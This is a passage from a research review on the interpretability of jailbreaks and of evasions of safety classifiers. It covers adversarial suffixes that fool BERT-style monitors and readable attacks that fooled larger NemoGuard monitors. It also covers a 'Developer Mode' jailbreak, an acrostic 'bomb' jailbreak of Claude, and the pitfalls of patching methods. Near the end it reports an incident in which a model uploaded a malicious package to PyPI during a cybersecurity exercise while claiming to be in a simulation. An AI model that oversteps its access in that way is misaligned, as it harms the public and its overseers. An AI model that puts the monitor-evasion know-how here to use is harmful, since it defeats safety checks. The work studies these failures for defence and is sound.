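Developers also use separate safety classifiers to label the inputs and outputs of chat models as safe or unsafe. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* (ICML 2026) examined how GCG suffixes mislead four classifiers from the BERT family, a group of transformers in which tokens can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. A suffix can therefore change the classifier's internal states at the request's tokens, which it cannot do in a GPT-style chat model, where tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens. The failure also differs because the classifier produces a wrong label instead of a reply.

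Activation patching and attribution patching showed the same two stages in all four classifiers. In the early layers, the MLPs at the suffix positions produce an adversarial signal, which the study calls a payload. The signal then reaches other positions through the attention keys of the suffix tokens. Because keys help set the attention weights, the suffix seems to work partly by changing how much attention it receives. Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching tends to underestimate the importance of keys, so this error is unlikely to explain why they appear important here.

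The location of the first stage is unsurprising because the two prompts first differ at the suffix. More strikingly, suffixes from independent searches relied on the same small set of MLP neurons. By interpreting these neurons, the researchers could write human-readable adversarial examples, which also misled NemoGuard safety monitors that were about ten times as large. The interpretation thus predicted failures on new inputs, even in models that had played no part in the search, which patching alone couldn't have shown.

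The readable examples might still work for a reason that has little to do with those neurons. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) found in *Shortcut Learning in Safety* that safety classifiers often rely on keywords that happened to accompany a certain label in their training data, and become much less accurate when the distribution of keywords changes. The neurons may detect such keywords, which would fit both studies. But someone who knew about the keywords but not the neurons might have written equally misleading examples. One test would be to reset the neurons to their values on ordinary text while a classifier processes the readable examples. If the classifier then gave the right label, the failure would depend on those neurons.

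### Whether the two accounts conflict

The classifier study contrasts its findings with earlier work on attention hijacking, but in both accounts attention carries the suffix's influence to other positions. The experiments intervene at different points in this process. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif patched attention outputs at the template tokens, after the information had left the suffix. Those outputs depend on the states at the suffix tokens, which already include everything the early MLPs added. If Gemma's early MLPs produced a payload like the one in the classifiers, the patch would include its effects and give the same result.

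The choice of component also shaped the findings of *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025), which studied toxicity classifiers built on BERT and the related model RoBERTa. It set the output of each of the 144 attention heads to zero in turn and located the weakness in heads. A search restricted to heads could not have found an MLP neuron, whatever the attack. On ordinary inputs, the two classifiers trained on the Jigsaw dataset each depended heavily on one head, 9.5 in one classifier and 6.1 in the other, while those trained on ToxiGen depended on many heads. The attacks replaced words instead of appending suffixes, so the comparison with GCG is loose.

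Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the models. In a chat model, the suffix can affect only what comes after it. To succeed, it must also keep the chat model complying for a whole reply, whereas it only has to make a classifier produce one wrong label.

Attention sinks suggest a way to combine the two accounts. The early MLPs may give the suffix tokens keys that attract attention. The classifier study would then explain how a suffix attracts attention, and the dominance results would describe the consequence. This is a conjecture, because the evidence for the two accounts comes from different kinds of model.

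Patching the early MLPs in Gemma could test this. A researcher would take two suffixes of equal token length, one that works on a given request and one that doesn't, and copy the early MLP outputs at the suffix positions from the unsuccessful attack into the successful one. If the model then refused and the dominance score fell, the MLPs would probably be helping the suffix to attract attention. If the model refused but the score stayed high, the MLPs would more likely be supplying the content that the heads copy. If the model still complied, that would suggest that the early MLP stage matters less in chat models than in classifiers.

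The two suffixes contain different tokens, so the copied outputs might disrupt the attack merely because they don't fit their new positions. Repeating the patch with MLP outputs from a second working suffix would control for this. If the attack still worked after that patch but failed after the one from the unsuccessful suffix, a simple mismatch could not explain the refusal.

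## Can a single jailbreak be explained on its own?

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif's findings describe what roughly 1,000 successful suffix attacks had in common, but don't explain why one of those suffixes worked on one particular request. A global account explains jailbreaks in general, while a local account explains why a certain prompt worked on a certain model.

The most common global account is that jailbreaks weaken a model's internal refusal signal. Some of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations by adding up a few directions at a time from a large dictionary. These directions are called features. Many correspond to concepts that people can name, and a person or a language model chooses the name by reading the texts on which the feature is most active.

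Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared jailbreaks that disguise a harmful request with versions that GPT-4o rewrote to make the harm obvious. In pairs where the model answered the disguised version but refused the obvious one, features linked to refusal were 73% weaker in the disguised version in Gemma-2-2B and 40% weaker in Llama-3.1-8B. For disguised prompts that the models refused anyway, the differences were only 18% and 10%.

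These averages fit the global account, but they do little to explain why a single prompt succeeds. The refusal signal will be weak in most runs where the model doesn't refuse, so citing that weakness as the explanation comes close to restating the outcome. The averages also differ between models. Features for harmful content were 49% weaker in Gemma's successful jailbreaks but only 10% weaker in Llama's. Refusal may also have several parts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for features specific to one category of refusal as well as features shared by all categories.

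### Earlier searches for what triggers refusal

In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) looked for early features that make a model refuse. They wrote three harmless prompts they expected to be near the border of refusal, such as "Develop a strategy for hugging a person", and Gemma-2-2B answered all of them. They then measured the refusal direction at layer 15 and used its gradient to find the layer 5 features that would strengthen it most.

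For the hugging prompt, the top feature represented sexual content. Adding it at the prompt's tokens made the model refuse, and the refusal mentioned sexually explicit material. Adding a feature for scams to a question about getting paid by a client made the model refuse to explain how to scam people. Randomly chosen features had less effect on the refusal direction, which suggests the method finds something specific. The wording of the refusals is weaker evidence, because a model may start to refuse and only then produce a reason that fits.

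The study came out of a two-week research sprint, and Lee, Breck and Arditi say they chose layer 5 arbitrarily. The study also shows only what could make the model refuse a harmless prompt, which may not be what a jailbreak removes from a harmful one.

Yeo and colleagues searched for features separately on each harmful prompt. They took the ten features in each layer whose directions were closest to the refusal direction, then used attribution patching to choose 20 from this pool. Reversing the sign of those features made both models answer harmful requests. Without the restricted pool, attribution patching often picked irrelevant features. But the restriction also excludes any feature that affects refusal while pointing in a different direction, as an early feature for code or fiction might well do.

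### How LOCA builds a local explanation

LOCA, short for "local, causal", starts from a jailbreak that worked and looks for a few changes that would make the model refuse it. Shubham Kumar and Narendra Ahuja introduced the method in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026). It works on one layer at a time:

1. Pair a plain request that the model refuses with a jailbreak version that it answers.
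2. Match each token of the jailbreak with a token of the plain request.
3. For every token and every feature, estimate how much closer to a refusal the model would get if that feature had its value from the plain request.
4. Make the change with the best estimate.
5. Run the model again and recompute all the estimates, with the earlier changes still in place.
6. Repeat until the model refuses, or until a set limit.

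Each change is a small denoising patch.

When the two prompts differ in length, LOCA repeats the states of the plain request's tokens to match the number of tokens in the jailbreak, or skips some if the plain request is longer. It matches the template tokens one to one.

The ranking in step 3 is attribution patching along a single feature at a single token. If $h_{j,i}$ is the jailbreak's state at token $i$, $h_{o,M(i)}$ is the state at the matched token of the plain request, and $v$ is the feature's direction, the estimate is

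$$d(i, v) = \left[\nabla_{h_{j,i}} D_{KL}(p_o \,\|\, p_j) \cdot v\right]\left[(h_{o,M(i)} - h_{j,i}) \cdot v\right]$$

Here $p_o$ and $p_j$ are the model's predictions for the first token of its reply to the plain request and to the jailbreak, respectively. The first bracket is the gradient along $v$, and the second is the change in activation along $v$. LOCA picks the token and feature for which the product is most negative, because this is the largest estimated fall in divergence.

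The change itself replaces only the part of the state that lies along $v$:

$$\tilde{h}_j = h_j - v v^{\top} h_j + v v^{\top} h_o$$

In an invented example where each state has two numbers, the jailbreak's state is (2, 1), the plain request's is (−1, 3), the feature's direction is (1, 0), and the gradient is (0.5, 0.2). The first bracket is 0.5 and the second is −3, so the estimate is −1.5. The patched state is (−1, 1), which takes its first number from the plain request and keeps its second from the jailbreak. When LOCA selects several overlapping features at the same token, it first converts them into perpendicular directions so that it doesn't apply the shared part twice.

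Recomputing the estimates matters for the same reason. Two features with almost the same direction will both rank near the top, but once LOCA has patched one, patching the other changes little. A method that ranks all changes once and takes the top 20 may select mostly near-duplicates.

### Results on four chat models

Kumar and Ahuja used 10,800 attacks produced by 35 jailbreak methods. They generated each model's replies, labeled them with an automatic classifier, and set aside 20% of the data for testing. From the test data, they kept only the pairs in which the plain request had failed to get a harmful answer and the jailbreak had succeeded. They allowed up to 20 changes per pair and counted refusal as restored when the most likely first token matched the first token of the reply to the plain request.

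| Model | Pairs that qualified | Where LOCA usually restored refusal | Average number of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 225 | early layers | 6 to 8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 438, of which 140 tested | layer 36 onwards | 9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 334 | by layer 10 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 222 | layer 22 | 10 |

The numbers above come from the paper's text, but the caption of its main figure, which covers Llama and Gemma-3, refers to 50 jailbreaks. The pairs also don't represent the 35 methods equally, because methods that often succeed contribute more pairs.

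On Llama, LOCA restored the refusal's first token for every pair by layer 7. Adapted versions of two earlier methods, one by Lee, Breck and Arditi and the other by Yeo and colleagues, usually failed even after 20 changes. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier methods because they were designed to change features at many tokens at once, while LOCA's test allows one token per change.

Kumar and Ahuja ran two ablations of LOCA on Gemma-2 that show where its improvement comes from. One averaged the gradient over all tokens and ranked the changes only once, much as the earlier methods do. The other used a separate gradient for each token but still ranked once. The full method did better than both on every measure, so recomputing the estimates helps even when the gradients are already specific to each token. The full method is still fast, taking about 7 seconds per jailbreak compared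 with 2 for the earlier methods.

The linear estimates were fairly accurate. Across 28,000 changes on Llama (20 for each of 200 jailbreaks at each of seven layers), the estimated and actual effects on divergence had a correlation of 0.81, with the largest errors at layer 3. This check covers only a small fraction of the candidate changes, so it can't reveal effective ones that LOCA passed over because their estimates were close to zero.

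LOCA's choice of tokens changed with depth. At layer 3 of Llama, it mostly changed tokens within the user's message. By layer 15 it favoured the template tokens, and nearly all its choices were punctuation. These two shifts overlap because Kumar and Ahuja classify every template token as punctuation. Some shift towards the template was inevitable, because the reply starts from the last template token. The more informative result is that punctuation marks inside the message still mattered at layer 15, possibly because the model stores a summary of a clause at the mark that ends it.

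### The "Developer Mode" case

Kumar and Ahuja examined one explanation in detail. The jailbreak tells Llama that it is in a privileged "Developer Mode" and then asks how to get firearms illegally. The prompt is about 670 tokens long and the autoencoder has more than 125,000 features, so LOCA selected from roughly 80 million possible changes at each step.

At layer 11, two changes were enough. The first strengthened a feature at the template token that names the assistant, where it is active after harmful requests. The second weakened a feature at a punctuation mark inside the jailbreak, one that is active after requests to write code. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the attack suppressed a concept associated with harmful requests and made the prompt resemble a harmless coding question.

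The link to code is the interesting part of this explanation because it is specific to this prompt. The global account would predict the other part, that a feature for harmful requests was too weak just before the reply, for almost any jailbreak. If the resemblance to a coding request matters, replacing "Developer Mode" with a privileged mode from some other line of work should make the attack less effective.

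At layer 3, LOCA needed five changes, and the explanation is much harder to follow:

| Token | Texts on which the feature is active | Change |
|---|---|---|
| part of "fabricating" | generic text, with no clear pattern | weakened |
| the assistant's name in the template | newsletters, cookies and log-ins | weakened |
| a punctuation mark | descriptions of chemical companies | weakened |
| another punctuation mark | descriptions of chemical companies | weakened |
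| the marker that closes the user's turn | generally harmless questions | strengthened |

Kumar and Ahuja read the first four changes as removing harmless concepts that the jailbreak had added. The last change doesn't fit this pattern, because strengthening a feature for harmless questions made the model refuse. They say they have probably misinterpreted this feature.

They deserve credit for reporting it, but the other four readings aren't much more secure. "Harmless" describes nearly all text, so the label could fit almost any feature whose removal leads to a refusal. It would help to run a blind test in which someone sees only the features' labels and guesses whether LOCA strengthened or weakened each one. If the guesses were no better than chance, the labels would not explain anything.

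The sets of changes at both layers include the assistant's name in the template and the same punctuation mark near the end of the message. I trust those positions more than the explanations given for them.

### What the plain request contributes

Kumar and Ahuja also tried matching the jailbreak's tokens to random tokens of the plain request, which worked about as well on Llama as stretching the request to fit. They call this counterintuitive and guess that most tokens in the plain request carry similar information about safety, so any of them can supply it.

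A less favourable possibility is that the plain request mainly supplies varied numbers and a target for the first token of the reply. LOCA searches millions of combinations for one where the difference between the two states happens to point towards refusal, and almost any set of states would provide some such differences.

The template tokens are an exception, because LOCA matched them one to one under every scheme. Comparing their states has a clear meaning, since the same token plays the same role after a plain request and after a jailbreak. The meaning is much less clear for tokens inside the message. The patch at "fabricating" replaced part of that token's state with the state of whichever word of the plain request happened to be matched with it, so the difference between the two states is hard to attribute to the attack.

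Patching from an unrelated refused request, and then from a harmless one, would help separate these possibilities. If information about harm is involved at all, patching from the harmless request should be much worse at restoring refusals, but in Kwon's experiments it restored them too.

### When the first word misleads

LOCA targets only the first token of the reply, which fails when the model begins both replies the same way. Kumar and Ahuja found that the first word was the same in 102 of 1,018 Llama pairs (10.0%) and 82 of 1,504 Gemma-2 pairs (5.5%). These pairs have almost no divergence to reduce, and the measure counts a refusal that did not happen.

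In one example, the jailbreak led the model to write a refusal first and then a second, compliant answer in "Developer Mode". In another, the jailbreak required a reply in numbered sections, starting with the Roman numeral "I". The model's usual refusal also starts with "I".

These pairs also make LOCA appear to need fewer changes than it does. If a tenth of the pairs need no changes and the overall average is six, the rest need about 6.7 on average. The difference is small, and Kumar and Ahuja point out that most of the problem comes from a few jailbreak methods that are easy to identify beforehand.

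Whether the rest of the reply is a refusal matters more than the first token. Kumar and Ahuja checked full replies for 50 Llama pairs and found fewer harmful answers with LOCA than with the earlier methods at every layer. But they checked the replies after all 20 changes, not after the six or so that restored the first token. Their classifier detects harmful answers, so a garbled reply could also count as a success for LOCA. Reading the full replies after the last necessary change would be a fairer test of the claim that six changes restore a refusal.

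### The smallest repair and the original cause

Even if six changes reliably restored refusal, they might not be the changes that made the attack work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a jailbreak weakens a feature for weapons by 0.05 at each of 100 tokens, and that together these changes lower the refusal score by 5. Reversing them would take 100 patches. A feature for formal apologies also differs between the prompts at one template token, and patching it there raises the score by 5. LOCA would select the apology feature, and the explanation would leave out the weapons feature.

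Preferring few changes favours concentrated causes over diffuse ones. LOCA also takes the best change at each step, which doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set. More importantly, there may be several small sets. One could test this by rerunning LOCA with the features from the first run excluded. If a different set of six changes restored the refusal just as well, it would be hard to call either set the reason for the jailbreak.

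Another check is noising, which here means making the same changes in the opposite direction during the plain request. If LOCA has found what the attack changed, this should weaken the refusal. The test would be easiest at the template tokens, where the two prompts line up. A weaker refusal would be much stronger evidence linking the chosen features to the attack than restoring the refusal is. A failed test wouldn't rule those features out, because the attack might also need other changes.

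### The jailbreak that Anthropic traced

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains a single jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic. The jailbreak hides the word "bomb" in the first letters of a four-word phrase. It tells the model to put the letters together, explain how to make what they spell, and answer immediately. The model wrote the word, began to comply, and started to refuse in its second sentence. When asked directly how to make a bomb, it refused at once.

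The researchers built a substitute for the model's MLPs out of 30 million features and traced how those features influenced one another on a given prompt, producing an attribution graph. They then tested hypotheses from the graph by changing features in the original model.

The graph indicated that the model worked out each letter separately and did not combine them internally before writing the word. At that stage, no part of the model represented the word "bomb", so it could not detect that the request was dangerous. This counts as a local explanation because it ties the failure to what this prompt does.

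The graph couldn't explain why the model kept going once it had written "bomb", because it shows what active features do and not why other features stayed inactive. Lindsey and colleagues compared the jailbreak with the direct question and found that features for "making a bomb" were active in the direct question but not yet at the written word in the jailbreak. Activating one of these features at that word, at ten times its later strength, could make the model refuse immediately. Activating more general features for "bomb" never raised the chance of refusal above 6% at any strength they tried. At that point, the model seems to have represented the topic of bombs but not yet the request to make one.

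They also noticed that the refusal began at a new sentence, and predicted that forbidding punctuation would delay it. The changed prompt made the jailbreak somewhat more effective, though they give no success rate. LOCA's explanations have not been tested this way on a new prompt. But the graph did not show how the sentence break works. When the researchers held the attention weights fixed, switching off the features for new sentences made the model refuse directly, but when the weights could change, the model kept complying. The main effect ran through attention, which their graphs don't explain.

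*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) says that the analysis did not reach a definitive explanation. That is fair for the jailbreak as a whole, but the explanation of its first word is well supported. Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from that quarter.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" mentions in passing a closer contrastive pair than the one it uses. Replacing "Mustard" with "Metabolism" in the phrase "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" keeps the hidden letter the same, but made the model very likely to refuse just after it had begun to comply. Comparing those two prompts could show what determines whether the model refuses at that point.

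### A refusal with a different cause

A preliminary follow-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) shows how a pair of prompts that looks sensible can mislead. The researchers wanted a failed jailbreak to compare with the successful one, so they chose a prompt that writes the word with spaces between its letters. The model refused it, and they expected this refusal to work much like its refusal of the direct question.

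The graph contained no features specific to making a bomb. This suggested that the verb in the request didn't matter, so the researchers replaced "make" with "detect". The model still refused, although the question was now harmless. It even refused when asked directly how to detect a "B O M B". It answered the harmless version normally when the prompt used the successful jailbreak's wording.

The failed jailbreak had itself triggered the refusal, possibly because spelled-out words resemble attacks from training. The graph couldn't confirm this, because it led back to parts of the computation that the substitute model doesn't capture. A patching experiment on that pair would have compared the successful jailbreak with the wrong kind of refusal, and would probably still have produced a list of important components. An easy precaution for any prompt the model refuses is to change the harmful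 verb to a harmless one and check that the model then answers.

### Explaining single failures in 2026

Anthropic has continued to investigate individual failures. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists attribution graphs among the methods the company tried. In September 2026, Anthropic published a more detailed assessment of four incidents in which its models gained access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The investigation relied on a similar kind of comparison, although these weren't adversarial failures, since nobody had altered the prompts to cause them.

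In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while claiming to be in a simulation. Anthropic edited the transcript at the point where the model was about to commit to this plan, then generated new continuations. Adding signs that the systems were real raised the share of continuations acknowledging that they might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share that went ahead with the plan stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from using that route.

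These edits test which parts of the text the behaviour depends on, but they do not locate the components behind it. Anthropic also used tools that translate activations into words, but says the results are only weak evidence of a mismatch between the model's statements and its internal state.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) give a reason for that caution in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. They collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary transcripts and measured how often each one still occurred after an edit to the prompt, sampling 30 responses per version of the prompt. They then asked AI agents to predict whether an edit would change the behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations, including one tool based on a sparse autoencoder, did no better than agents that had read only the transcript. The tools' output usually included the relevant part of the prompt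 and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them.

This result doesn't carry over directly to LOCA, because LOCA intervenes on the model and most of the behaviours tested were simpler than jailbreaks. But the same test would suit LOCA well. One group of predictors could read only a jailbreak, while another also read LOCA's explanation of it, and both would predict which small edits stop the attack. If the explanation didn't improve their predictions, LOCA would still restore refusals efficiently, but its list of features would add little to our understanding of the prompt.

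## When does patching point to the wrong component?

LOCA can restore a refusal by changing features that may have had little to do with the attack. Even with accurate measurements, other kinds of patching can also mislead by showing no effect for a component that contributes to the failure, or a large effect for one that normally plays no part in it.

### Heads that share a job

Suppose a refusal depends on two heads, A and B, and an attack changes both. As in the earlier invented example, the refusal score is +4 in the passing run and −2 in the failing run. The patching results depend on whether refusal takes one of the heads or both:

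| Patch | One head is enough | Refusal takes both heads |
|---|---|---|
| Noising A alone | score stays at +4, effect 0 | score falls to −2, effect 1 |
| Denoising A alone | score rises to +4, effect 1 | score stays at −2, effect 0 |
| Patching A and B together, in either direction | effect 1 | effect 1 |

Patching B alone gives the same results as patching A alone. A study using only noising would miss both heads in the first case, and one using only denoising would miss both in the second.

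Patching in both directions solves the problem for two heads, but not for larger groups. If refusal requires any two of three heads, noising one head leaves two working, and denoising one restores only one. Neither patch has any effect, although the three heads fully control refusal. Only patching several heads at once would reveal them, and GPT-2 Small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 groups of three.

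Heads share jobs in real models. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the John and Mary task, the right name's lead over the wrong one starts at 2.57 and falls by only 0.28 when GPT-2 Small's three main name-copying heads are removed, because eight backup heads compensate.

To find such backups without testing every group, they measure each head's effect twice, once with the three main heads in place and once with them removed. They then rank the heads by how much the effect grows:

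$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed after } S) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed alone})$$

Here $S$ is the set of main heads and $\mathcal{E}$ measures how far the model's predictions move. This ranking separated the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUROC of 0.941. Removing one head at a time scored 0.603, not much better than chance. The best method that used only the intact model, Kramár and colleagues' improved version of attribution patching, scored 0.665. When Gong and colleagues replaced $S$ with other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the ranking does not merely pick out heads that matter more in any damaged model.

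The test favours the method somewhat, because the original study of this circuit also identified the backups by removing the main heads. The method also needs a starting set of main heads, which a sweep over single heads would not provide in the case where any two of three heads are enough.

The same procedure could show whether other heads took over when Deng and colleagues switched off the three continuation heads in LLaMA-2. If so, those other heads should affect the attack more when the three are off than when they are on.

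### Later components that compensate

Backup heads are one example of self-repair, in which later components make up for a change to an earlier one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured what each later layer added directly to the logit of the model's original answer.

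A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and some late MLPs that normally lower the answer's logit lowered it less. At the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. An earlier hypothesis was that dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random, caused this recovery, but this model was trained without it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect with single heads and ordinary text. They define

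$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 directly to the right token's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair. Self-repair has been found in several model families, but was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes removing a helpful head even improved the prediction.

Layer normalisation may have produced 30% of the repair. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream vector, and normalisation then scales up what remains. This can raise the correct token's logit without any later head or neuron responding.

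Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the rest is mostly not repair either. On their account, the components that seem to step in were already opposing the removed one, and the opposition ends when its target disappears. They describe a later component's contribution as

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the earlier component's signal, with 1 for its normal value, 0 for no signal and −1 for its value on the opposite prompt. A component with a negative $\gamma$ is a counterweight.

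In an invented example, a head adds $4\lambda$ to the refusal score and a later neuron adds $1 - 2\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is 1 normally and 0 when the head's signal is removed. Normally the head adds 4 and the neuron adds −1, for a total of 3. When the signal is removed, the head adds nothing and the neuron adds 1, so the score falls by 2 instead of 4. The neuron appears to have switched from opposing the refusal to supporting it, although its formula hasn't changed.

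To test this, Ahmad and colleagues used pairs of true and false statements in four chat models. They made stepwise changes to the one or two neurons that contributed most to the verdict and measured how later components responded. Of 81 later neurons and directions, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights. Straight lines fitted to three steps predicted the steps in between fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model, whereas a dormant backup would do nothing until the signal fell below some level, then switch on. The researchers chose these 81 components because the components' weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the share of counterweights elsewhere could be quite different.

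Components often oppose each other in ordinary runs. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous one wrote. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2. GPT-2 has the best-known backup heads but did not show this pattern, so correction between neighbouring layers can't account for all self-repair.

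A small patching effect means different things under the two explanations. If another component was already opposing the head, then 2 is the head's correct net contribution. If a backup component became active only after the patch, the effect understates what the head does in an ordinary run.

Removing both components is not a conclusive test. In the invented example, removing the neuron alone raises the score by 1, and removing the head alone lowers it by 2. These effects add up to a drop of 1, but removing both lowers the score by 3. Gong and colleagues found the same kind of excess in GPT-2 Small, where joint removal did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals added together. Copying in a quarter, half and three-quarters of the change would be more informative, because it would distinguish a gradual response from a sudden one.

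### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Some methods, including LOCA, patch only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. This is more precise than replacing the whole activation, but it can make an uninvolved component look important.

Suppose a component's activation has two numbers, and later components use only the second. The activation is (1, 0) in the passing run and (−1, 0) in the failing run. The second number is zero in both, so this component contributes nothing to the difference between the outputs. Now patch the failing run along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The amount along $v$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$ in the passing run and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ in the failing run, so the patched activation is

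$$(-1, 0) + \left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}} + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\tfrac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first differs between the runs but doesn't affect the output, while the second affects the output but is zero in both runs. Patching along the diagonal between them changes the output by making the second coordinate nonzero. If positive values of that coordinate favour refusal, the researcher will seem to have found a direction that controls it. Patching the whole activation exposes the mistake, because it gives (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged.

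Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* and found a case of it in GPT-2 Small. Their prompt pairs mention John and Mary and differ only in which name comes first. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it produces the desired output. They ran it on the hidden neurons of the layer 8 MLP and on the residual stream after layer 8.

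| Patch | Logit difference removed | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A negative figure means the patch increased the original answer's lead, and a figure above 100% means the other name took the lead on average. The "ignored part" of the MLP direction is what the MLP's output weights multiply to zero. Leaving out this part should make little difference to a genuine direction's effect, but doing so removed most of the MLP direction's effect. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect, and Makelov and colleagues consider directions in the residual stream less prone to the illusion.

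Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute both the label and the evidence in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers. They argue, among other things, that the test rejects a clearly correct direction. In their example, a network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, so the third value carries the signal. Patching the third value from an input of 5 into an input of 1 correctly changes the output to 5, but leaving out the ignored part of that direction gives only 1.8.

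This example doesn't work as Wu and colleagues intend. The remaining direction, (0, 0.4, 0.2), has a length of about 0.45, but patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1. Rescaled to length 1, the patch gives exactly 5, and the correct direction passes the test. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that this rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but it removes the discrepancy.

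Their objection to the measurements is stronger. Patching the MLP direction flipped only about 4% of predictions, which they regard as finding nothing. A direction can remove half the logit difference without changing the answer, especially if the difference was small to begin with. Counting flipped answers would have avoided the mistake, but most patching sweeps use the logit difference, so the illusion could easily lead researchers to shortlist the wrong component.

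Makelov and colleagues also looked for the illusion in factual recall, where they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only force one particular answer. They recommend fitting a direction on many examples and testing it on others. The same objection would apply to any direction fitted to a single jailbreak.

Whether "illusion" is the right word depends partly on what the patching result is used for. Someone steering a model may not care whether a direction works through a normally inactive route, but this matters a great deal for a claim about what an attack changed. That claim is much safer if patching the whole component also produces the effect, if the effect remains after removing the ignored part of the direction, and if the direction works on new prompts.

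### States that no prompt produces

Replacing a whole component avoids the problem with single directions, but it still mixes two runs. After a denoising patch, one head's output comes from a run in which the model refuses, while the other heads in its layer keep their outputs from a run in which it complies. The sum of these outputs may be a state that no prompt would produce.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls a unit, direction or group of components a hidden pathway if it is inactive on natural inputs but becomes active and affects behaviour under an intervention. The unusual states that an intervention creates are harmless if whatever is unusual about them has no effect on later components, but pernicious if they activate a hidden pathway that changes the answer.

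The software library *reward-lens* checks for this by estimating the normal distribution of each component's activations and flagging any patched activation whose Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the data's spread and correlation, is above 2. It treats a flagged activation as pernicious if the patch moves the output by at least 10% of the original difference. Taken literally, the threshold of 2 is far too low for large vectors. In normally distributed data with 768 dimensions, a typical point has a distance of about 28, so the check would flag nearly every activation.

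Distance itself is an unreliable guide, so a better threshold would not be enough. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Switching the pathways off showed which of about 1.4 million interventions had depended on them. The tasks were choosing between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she".

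On the pronoun task, the distance from a patched state to the nearest natural one was worse than chance at identifying successes that came through a planted pathway (AUROC 0.21 to 0.46). The patched states behind these successes tended to be closer to natural states than those behind genuine successes. Mahalanobis distance varied widely across settings, with AUROC from 0.28 to 0.82.

After the patch, Liu and Chen's alternative holds later MLP neurons within the ranges seen in ordinary runs with the same answer and measures how much of the decision disappears. The method scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

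For ordinary patching, the results are fairly reassuring. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range, and no successful patch of the whole state did. But the check detects at most 2.6% of the cases that involve only unusual combinations, so those could be more common.

Patching is more likely to point to the wrong component when it uses optimised directions. On the pronoun task, between 81% and 100% of DAS successes went through the planted pathways when those pathways could push neurons out of range. Even in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of DAS successes on the verb task looked suspicious when Liu and Chen barred the method from using the most obvious directions.

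An adversarial suffix may work by activating something that ordinary text never activates. If the natural range is based only on ordinary text, a check against it could reject the component that causes the failure. The reference runs should therefore include real attacks, preferably ones that weren't used to find the component.

### Would another search find the same components?

The component a search finds may also depend on the examples used. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) tested this with addition in Gemma-2-2B, dividing the problems into 64 groups by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. For each group, he ranked more than 79,000 connections between components by their effect on the answer.

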